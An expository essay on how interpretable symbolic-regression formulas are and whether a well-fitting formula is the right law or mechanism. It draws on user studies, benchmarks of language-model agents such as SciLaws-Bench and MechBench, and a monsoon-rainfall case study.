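A formula can be simulatable, meaning a person can work through its calculation, without being decomposable, meaning each of its parts makes sense to a reader. If someone renames the distance column x₁, the formula x₁·√x₁ is as easy to calculate as before, but a reader can no longer say what its parts mean. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), however, treats every simulatable model as decomposable.

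### What makes a formula hard to read

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured both properties with an online quiz. They generated 1,000 random formulas, gave each person eight multiple-choice questions, four on each property, and asked how confident the person was in each answer. They advertised the quiz to university departments, on Twitter and in a Reddit forum about mathematics, and received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers.

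One question on simulatability asked people to estimate (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. A question on decomposability asked whether 5·√(sin(x − 3.14)) is bounded and always defined for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded but undefined for positive x, where the sine is negative. Decomposability questions like this one test less than Lipton's definition requires, because the parts of a random formula have no meaning to explain.

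Virgolin and colleagues then grouped formulas with the same structural counts and kept the 73 groups that had at least ten answers. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a formula to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2·size − 0.5·operations − 3.4·non-arithmetic operations − 4.5·nested non-arithmetic operations.

A formula's size is its number of nodes. Non-arithmetic operations are functions such as sines and square roots, and they are nested when they act directly on the result of another function. A score of 100 would mean that everyone answered correctly with full confidence.

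| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.84·a | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| a·√a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| a·√a − 0.000305·a − 0.000069 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 71.2 |
| sin(exp(a)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |

The formula sin(exp(a)) is shorter than both Kepler's law and the ten-node formula but scores lower than either. Applying a function directly to another function lowers the score by 8.6 points, as much as nine or ten additions of a variable with a plus sign, which lower it by 0.9 points each. A program that only counts nodes would therefore often choose the formula that people find harder to understand.

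The score is a rough guide, with an R² of about 0.5 and an average error of 26%. The 7.7-point gap between a·√a and sin(exp(a)) is therefore too small to show which formula people would find easier. The quiz formulas contained sines, cosines, roots and powers but no exp function, so the score for sin(exp(a)) relies on the assumption that people find exp about as hard as the others.

Virgolin and colleagues replaced the node count in a genetic program with the score and ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets. The version with the score usually found more accurate formulas. They were often slightly longer but had fewer functions and less nesting. The researchers judged them at least as easy to interpret but did not test them on other people. A successor, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), learns a separate score for each user by asking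 for feedback during the search.

An earlier study tested something different. Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 20 people with postgraduate training a series of expressions for 10 seconds each. The participants then wrote each one down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). They found everything with up to seven nodes easy. Size alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the ratings, but expressions of the same size could differ a lot. These three all have 11 nodes, and the last column gives their scores by the quiz formula:

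| Expression | Median difficulty | Correct copies, of 20 | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 0.375 | 12 | 59.8 |
| z/x + (x/y)/(t/u) | 0.625 | 7 | 74.4 |
| (t·x)/u − (y − z)/x | 0.625 | 2 | 74.4 |

Icke and Rosenberg concluded that nesting makes an expression harder to understand and that a few compact blocks make it easier. The two studies agree about nesting but rank these expressions in opposite orders. A row of four logarithms is easy to remember because it repeats a pattern, but working out its value means computing all four. Which expression is easier to understand therefore depends on what the reader has to do with it.

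### An expert judges formulas for COVID-19

Both studies used formulas that weren't tied to any real subject. The 2022 SRBench competition included a more realistic test, which *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes. In the real-data part, programs had to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State from the previous days' figures.

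An infectious-disease expert, who was one of the paper's authors, looked at the best model from each program. The screen showed the formula, its accuracy and simplicity scores, plots of its predictions and the name of the program. The expert then rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, which is low if any of the three is low.

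uDSR won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21, a program that samples new formulas by editing its best ones. Operon came fourth with 4.80 and PySR sixth with 4.17. uDSR's formulas were fairly simple and plausible, and its accurate model for deaths was linear apart from one product of two variables. Since the ranking combines three measures, it doesn't show whose formulas the expert trusted most.

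Even a specialist found the judging difficult, and first had to decide what counted as an interpretable model. Comparing models in pairs would have been more consistent, but with eight programs it would have required 28 comparisons for each of the three quantities. De Franca and colleagues also acknowledge that their simplicity score, based on the number of nodes, can mislead. For example, f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, yet the longer formula can be easier to reason about.

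One expert judged the formulas in the competition and could see which program had produced each one. The expert didn't judge any black-box models, so the result can't show whether an expert would trust a formula more than a neural network.

### Applying explanation methods to formulas

Most methods for explaining black-box models also work on formulas. One is to calculate the partial effect, the derivative of the prediction with respect to a variable. For Kepler's law it is 1.5·√a, where a is the planet's distance from the Sun in Earth–Sun distances. At the Earth's distance this is 1.5, so a planet 0.01 Earth–Sun distances farther out would take about 0.015 years longer to orbit.

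*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) tested how accurate such explanations are. Aldeia and de França fitted ten kinds of model to noise-free data from 100 physics equations. Two were the symbolic regression programs Operon and ITEA, and the others ranged from linear regression to neural networks. They then applied each explanation method to both the fitted model and the true equation and compared the results.

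The symbolic regression programs gave the most faithful explanations with every method except LIME. Together they found the exact equation for only about 42% of the problems, but their explanations were usually close to the truth even when the formula was wrong.

The explanations were poor when the programs chose the wrong variables. In one harder problem, the target was 6.87 + 11·cos(7.23·x³) and the other four variables were irrelevant. ITEA returned a sum of nine cosines that used all five variables. At some points, its partial effects assigned no importance to x and a great deal to one or two irrelevant variables.

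These results support the accuracy of the formulas more than their readability. The typical formula had 50 nodes for Operon and 100 for ITEA, and a reader who needs an explanation method to understand a formula of that size is in much the same position as the user of a black-box model. A formula's partial effects can be computed exactly, but so can a neural network's, since training one already relies on exact derivatives.

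### Long formulas, rival formulas and unnamed variables

Aldeia himself suggests that formulas with more than about 10 or 20 nodes may strain readers, and asks whether symbolic regression is worthwhile when only a long formula will fit the data. Lipton similarly argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By that standard, a 50-node formula is not clearly more transparent than the network with 31 numbers.

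The usual reply is that users can choose a shorter formula from the Pareto front and see exactly how much accuracy they lose. This works when a short formula fits reasonably well.

Another reply is to explain the formula in words. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) note that even small formulas can be hard to understand for experts without much mathematical training. They had one language model describe a formula and another turn the description back into a formula. If the two formulas differed by more than a small tolerance at any of 200 test points, the first model wrote a more detailed description. This produced an accurate description in 84% of 250 runs, though the researchers have not yet tested whether the descriptions help people.

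An accurate description of a formula can also mislead readers if the formula leaves out variables that matter. On one dataset, PySR always returned x₁·x₂, with an R² of 0.997, and every description of it passed the check. The true formula was √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²), so a reader would not learn from the descriptions that x₀ and x₃ mattered.

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that the field confuses having few terms with being understandable. They would reserve the word "interpretable" for models that help a scientist understand a mechanism. A formula can be useful without meeting this demanding standard, as Kepler's third law is for calculating orbital periods.

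Several formulas may also fit the data equally well but suggest different accounts of it. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of collisions between atomic nuclei, ran PySR 25 times. Some of the resulting formulas had similar accuracy and complexity but noticeably different shapes when plotted. To choose among them, the study picked the formula that most resembled the output of a neural network, which is itself a black-box model.

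Neural networks have the same problem, since networks trained from different starting points can fit the data equally well and give different predictions elsewhere. With formulas, an expert can at least read the competing formulas and reject the implausible ones. *rEGGression* (2025) is a tool that helps with this by letting the user filter the formulas from a search by size or pattern and count the building blocks that recur.

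A formula's variables may have no clear meaning. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) presents formulas for predicting patients' survival that outperformed two standard readable methods on three datasets and were often smaller. But the paper does not try to explain what the variables mean, and claims only that the formulas "stand a chance of being interpretable".

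Meaningful variables make a formula much easier to discuss. *SeqMaestro* (2026) gives a formula that predicts a signal called the polymerase track from four named features of a DNA sequence. One feature, the number of "ETS-like cores", appears with a minus sign inside an exponential, so a biologist can see that raising it by one unit cuts that term to 37% of its value and ask whether this makes sense. Even then, the parameters can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a linear model seems to show that vaccination raises or lowers the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and other risk factors.

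### Formulas against other readable models

Formulas are one of several kinds of model that people can read. A shallow decision tree makes predictions from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. A tree with four possible outcomes could give 0.62 years for Mercury, Venus and Earth and the exact period for each of the other three planets. It is easy to follow, but it would predict 29 years for Uranus, which takes 84. An additive model learns a curve for each input and adds up the results, so the user can plot each curve. It can only approximate the law for two stars, √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)), because the effect of distance depends on the masses.

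Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared nine readable methods on 137 real regression datasets. PySR and explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, were the most accurate. Decision trees at most six levels deep did worse, and linear models were near the bottom. PySR's accuracy supports using formulas, but explainable boosting machines did as well or better. Billa and colleagues did not rank the methods by readability, because they know of no objective way to compare it across such different models.

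Recent user studies don't fill this gap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people, from novices to experts, on a new kind of additive model whose curves can change with the values of other inputs. After some instruction, they answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people judged solutions to combinatorial problems, and their preferences were significantly linked to the solutions' complexity. Neither study was about formulas. The edit-distance study by Matsubara and colleagues used formulas, but participants rated how closely they resembled the true one, not how well they understood them.

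An older experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues comes closer. They asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model and showed its formula to only some of them. People who saw a formula with few variables were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

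That goes against Rudin's argument that readable models help people catch errors, though readers with more time and expertise may do better. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that relied on the model would have given them less care. Aldeia and de França mention a similar case in which researchers found the asthma pattern by inspecting a readable, rule-based model and then looked into its cause.

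## Whether a formula that fits is a law that can be trusted

The pneumonia model in Lipton's example made accurate predictions but would have misled a hospital that relied on it. A formula that fits can mislead in the same way, depending on what a scientist claims for it. The most modest claim is that the formula predicts new measurements. A stronger claim is that it is the right law, with the correct form. The strongest is that it reflects the mechanism, the hidden parts and interactions that produce the law.

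The quadratic T = 1.12a + 0.207a² closely fits the planets as far as Saturn, but its error for Neptune showed that it isn't the right law. Kepler's T = a·√a is the right law, but it doesn't explain why planets move that way. Newton supplied the mechanism. The Sun's gravity gives a planet an acceleration of GM/a², where G is the gravitational constant and M the Sun's mass, and a circular orbit with period T requires an acceleration of 4π²a/T². Setting the two equal gives T² = 4π²a³/(GM), which is Kepler's law.

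A different mechanism could produce the same law. René Descartes thought that a whirlpool of invisible matter carried the planets round the Sun. If the whirlpool's speed fell with distance a as 1/√a, each planet's period would be proportional to a·√a, as Kepler found. The planets' distances and periods fit both accounts, but comets are evidence against the whirlpool, because some go round the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets and a whirlpool would sweep them back.

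*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also distinguishes causal claims, which describe what happens if someone intervenes. The pneumonia model failed as a causal claim. Some laws may explain more than others even without a mechanism. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that the term "phenomenological law" is used in several senses, and that only some of these laws are explanatory.

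### Good predictions from the wrong law

SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, scores prediction and scientific validity separately. It has 118 problems from active research in six disciplines, with about 8 million data points and at least one published formula for each problem. Fourteen language models attempted the problems as agents that could run Python code and take up to 30 turns per problem.

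In the part that uses real data, an agent receives measurements and proposes a formula. The fit score compares the formula's error on held-out data with the best published formula's error. Matching that error scores 0.5, halving it scores 0.75, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The validity score is the share of requirements from the scientific literature that the formula meets, but it drops to zero if the formula hides a lookup table or has too many fitted constants. GPT-6 had the highest averages, 0.51 for fit and 0.83 for validity.

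Huang and colleagues then compared pairs of models that had different fit scores on the same problem. The better-fitting model also had the higher validity in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the fit scores differed by at least 0.4, the figure rose to 66.4%. They counted a tie in validity as half an agreement, which pulls both figures towards 50%, so the link between fit and validity may be somewhat stronger than it appears.

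One problem concerned how readily gold nuclei absorb neutrons of different energies. Absorption peaks sharply at certain energies, called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula of any model, with a fit of 0.73, but the formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that was not in the data. It met two of the five requirements and also failed the check on lookup tables and constants, so its validity was zero. A narrow peak between data points does not raise the error score, but a physicist who believed the formula would look for a nuclear state to explain the peak.

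Plausible formulas can also predict badly. In another problem, models had to describe how a measure of the proton's electric charge changes with Q², which is larger in more violent collisions. The training data stopped at a Q² of 1.83, and the test data ran from 2.07 to 5.85. Eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit, though seven of those eight had perfect validity.

In the other part of the benchmark, the agent chooses which measurements to take from a simulator and has to find a law made by adding new terms to a published one. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of problems, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

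Remembering the published formula helped models recover that part of the law but not the new terms. Huang and colleagues first asked each model to write the published formula from the variables alone. On problems where every model could do this, the agents later recovered the published form 92% of the time, compared with 61% on problems where none could. They recovered the complete law 12% to 13% of the time in both cases. On a problem about light passing through a solution, all fourteen models found the published law, but none found the complete one.

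Agents also submitted worse formulas than the best they had found. On a version of the atmospheric carbon dioxide record, GPT-5.5 tried an exponential trend, which was the hidden form, but then submitted a quadratic. On real data, the best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried had a fit score 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. No agent could have closed the gap entirely, because Huang and colleagues identified the best formula using held-out data that the agents never saw.

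A test of selection alone gave clearer evidence. GPT-5.4-mini picked one formula from each group of five of its own final formulas. In 60% of its picks, another formula in the group was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one of them.

### The right law with the wrong mechanism

Zihan Yu and colleagues, from the Tsinghua group behind SRHarness, built MechBench, a set of 512 problems based on 16 families of known mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They alter each mechanism so that an agent can't recite a textbook answer, making five changes in some of the hardest problems. The agent is given measurements and a description of the scientific setting, but not the mechanism's internal variables, and has to return both the law and the mechanism.

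MechBench scores a submitted mechanism with probes, each of which checks whether the mechanism gives the correct value for an internal quantity that the law alone does not determine. 机器之心 gives the example of a planet's acceleration towards the Sun, which follows from Newton's mechanism but doesn't appear in Kepler's law.

The example is simplified, because anyone who assumes a circular orbit can also calculate the acceleration from the distance and period. A probe can distinguish two mechanisms only if they predict different results. If a stone were released from rest at the Earth's distance from the Sun, gravity would pull it straight inwards, while a whirlpool would sweep it sideways. Yu and colleagues therefore look for rival mechanisms that are equally plausible and produce the same observations, and exclude problems where the data can't distinguish them.

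They used a core set of 80 problems for detailed analysis. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in 机器之心.

| Core problems, of 80 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right law | 28 (35.0%) | 58 (72.5%) |
| Right mechanism | 11 (13.75%) | 38 (47.5%) |
| Right law, wrong mechanism | 18 | 25 |
| Right mechanism, wrong law | 1 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra found twice as many laws as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as many mechanisms, but 43% of its correct laws came with a wrong mechanism. In the five problems in the last row, the mechanism was right but the law was wrong, perhaps because the agent made a mistake in deriving the law from the mechanism. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) classifies a related case as "unstable recovery", in which an agent reports a law that has the right form but fails the test of prediction.

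Given the correct law, GPT-5.6 Sol found the mechanism in 45% of the core problems, up from 13.75% without it. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in finding the law, but even with it, the model failed on more than half of the problems.

In biology, many different mechanisms produce the same curves. Suppose a population has 3 births and 1 death per 100 animals each year. It grows exactly like a population with 2 births and no deaths. Counts of the animals fit both cases, so someone would have to mark individuals to tell them apart.

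In *SysBio-SR*, Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs get the curves right but the reactions wrong. They collected 198 published models of biological systems, each a set of equations for how up to five quantities change over time. They gave each program 512 points from one simulated run and tested it on a second run that started from different values. For 161 of the systems, they also compared the reactions in the program's answer with the true ones. They scored this comparison with F1, which combines the share of proposed reactions that are correct with the share of true reactions found. A perfect score is 1.

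One of the models, which Munz and colleagues published in 2009, describes a zombie outbreak. Two programs, SISR and KineSelect, both predicted the new run with an R² of 1.00, but their F1 scores for the reactions were 0.43 and 0.92, respectively. Over all 161 systems, KineSelect, which Rao and colleagues designed themselves, had the best average F1, at 0.447. Its F1 was only 0.059 for reactions that level off as an enzyme becomes fully occupied.

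The comparison of reactions included only three of the eleven methods, because general programs such as PySR return equations without dividing them into reactions. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a single run may cover too little of a system's behaviour to distinguish between rival mechanisms, so some of the wrong reactions may be due to limited data.

Another way to test a mechanism is to ask what it implies when conditions change. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, combined mechanisms from 244 papers with the measured conditions in 150 real datasets, and had agents describe the mechanism behind the results. A separate language model read only the description and predicted whether an outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. With the best agent's descriptions, it was right 64.9% of the time on easy tasks and 50.8%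 on hard ones. With a description of the true mechanism, it was right 87.6% and 82.9% of the time, so the second model's misreadings explain only part of the errors made with the agent's descriptions.

Agents can also defend a correct result with wrong reasoning. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 runs in which a coding agent tried to rediscover a known method for identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed. *EurekaBench* (2026), in which agents run long series of experiments, found that the strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored much lower on scientific insight.

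### Equations for monsoon rain

The monsoon study by Ferretti and colleagues shows how scientists can check a formula when nobody knows the true law. Summer rain in South Asia depends on how moist the lower atmosphere is and how easily air can rise, but meteorologists disagree about how these combine. A widely used measure, lower-tropospheric buoyancy, adds them together. Ferretti and colleagues looked for a better formula in 21 summers of data, with about 10 million samples that each cover three hours in one square of a map grid.

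Humidity and temperature vary with height, which gave PySR too many inputs to search. The researchers first trained a neural network that learned to reduce each vertical profile to one weighted average. They then ran PySR on these averages, fitting the rainfall data directly and not the network's predictions. The formula they chose from the atmospheric inputs was

rain = exp(λ·max(M, I)³) − 1,

or zero if this is negative. Here M measures moisture, I measures instability (how readily air rises), and λ is a fitted constant. The formula uses whichever of M and I is larger instead of adding them.

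All three of Ferretti and colleagues' PySR searches found this structure, although each used a different 2.5% sample of the data. They also refitted the formula in two versions that add M and I, each with an extra constant. On the test data, R² fell from 0.32 to 0.27 in one version and 0.31 in the other. The drop to 0.31 is small, so the evidence that moisture and instability compete is modest.

They had chosen the formulas and fitted the constants on data from 2000 to 2017. The test data came from 2018 to 2020:

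| Model | R², 2018–2020 |
|---|---|
| Formula using only the buoyancy measure | 0.28 |
| Formula with max(M, I) | 0.32 |
| The same formula with a correction for surface conditions | 0.42 |
| Neural network with the averages and surface conditions | 0.50 |
| Neural network with full vertical profiles | 0.58 |

The researchers then checked whether each formula responded to its inputs as physics requires. More moisture should not reduce rain, and neither should warmer, moister air near the ground. Rain should also not increase if the air higher up warms while the air near the ground stays the same. The formula with max(M, I) meets all three requirements for every possible input.

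The formula with the surface correction broke the rule about air near the ground at 11.1% of the test points. The cause was visible in the formula, which multiplied the term for that air by (0.70 − L)³, where L is the share of the grid square that is land. This factor became negative wherever L was above 0.70. The researchers added a constant that keeps the term's weight from falling below zero and refitted the formula, and its R² stayed at 0.42.

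Ferretti and colleagues do not claim that the formula describes causes. Heat rising from the sea goes with heavier rain, but storms also produce winds that draw more heat from the sea. The rainfall figures come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, so the formula describes rain as that model represents it. The formula does much better over the ocean, with an R² of 0.52, than over land, where the surface correction added almost nothing and made the daily timing of rain worse. The evidence supports the formula as a compact, physically sensible way to predict part of the rainfall in ERA5, but is weaker evidence about the mechanism.

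### Checks that work for any model

Testing on new conditions is the most important check, and it works equally well for a neural network. The test has to change something that the original data held fixed. The planets in the original data all orbit the Sun, so adding more of the Sun's planets could not show that the period also depends on the star's mass. For a planet orbiting a star twice as heavy as the Sun, T = a·√a gives a period 41% too long.

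*Unsatz* (2026) argues that people should judge a model by its predictions rather than its formula, because different formulas can describe the same system. It tests models outside the range of the data, after interventions, and over long periods. A black-box model could pass all three tests, although the formula for dark matter held up better than the network on the densest halos.

Comparing rival models shows how far the data determine a prediction. In the proton problem, GPT-5.4-mini fitted several formulas with training errors of about 0.012, but at a Q² of 5.85 their predictions ranged from 0.088 to 1.02. Someone who saw only one formula would not have known about this disagreement. Users of neural networks can make a similar check by training several networks and comparing their predictions.

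Repeating the search with different random seeds is a similar check. A user can see whether the runs produce formulas with the same structure, as well as whether their predictions agree. Networks can usefully be compared only by their predictions, because two that behave alike may have completely different weights. Agreement between formulas is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because every run uses the same building blocks and the same kind of data. In the tests by Mayrhuber and colleagues, PySR returned the same wrong formula for one dataset every time.

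A scientist can test rival models by running a new experiment where their predictions differ most. For the proton, that would be at a high Q². Some questions need a different kind of experiment. In Newton's version of Kepler's law, G and M affect the period only through their product. Doubling G and halving M leaves every period unchanged, so measurements of planets can't determine either number alone. Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment, which measured the attraction between lead balls, made it possible to separate them.

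*LLM-IDEA* (2026) automates this reasoning with a program that calculates how each measurement would change if each parameter changed slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every measurement the same, the program reports which parameters the data can't separate. It then ranks new experiments by how well they would separate those parameters, or reports that no experiment of the current kind would. The calculation works for any model with adjustable parameters, but it is of little use for a neural network, whose individual weights have no physical meaning.

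### Checks that need a formula

A formula lets the user check units, but the check is often weak because a fitted constant can take whatever units make the formula balance. The monsoon formula contains a constant of 0.41 kelvin per percentage point of humidity, which converts moisture into the units of instability so the two can be compared. The check is stricter when the constants are known quantities, such as G and M, whose units are fixed.

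Another check is whether a formula behaves sensibly at extreme inputs. The ten-node formula for the planets, a·√a − 0.000305·a − 0.000069, gives a negative orbital period at distances below about 0.0017 Earth–Sun distances. That is well inside the Sun, so the error would never matter in practice, but it suggests that the extra terms have no physical meaning. A user can also test a neural network at extreme inputs, but only at the points they think to try.

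The same difference applies to the monsoon requirements. Calculating how a network's prediction changes with humidity at each of a million data points doesn't show what happens between them. For the formula with max(M, I), checking that its constants are positive is enough to know that it responds in the right direction everywhere. An engineer can build a network with the same guarantee, but has to decide to do so before training. Ferretti and colleagues found the fault in their formula afterwards, traced it to one factor and repaired it.

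A formula, unlike a black-box model, can be derived from a theory. Cornelio and colleagues used Newton's theory in this way to choose between their formulas for binary stars. Deriving a law can also correct it. Newton's theory implies that a planet also pulls on the Sun, so the planet's period depends slightly on its own mass. Jupiter's period of nearly twelve years is therefore about two days shorter than Kepler's law gives.
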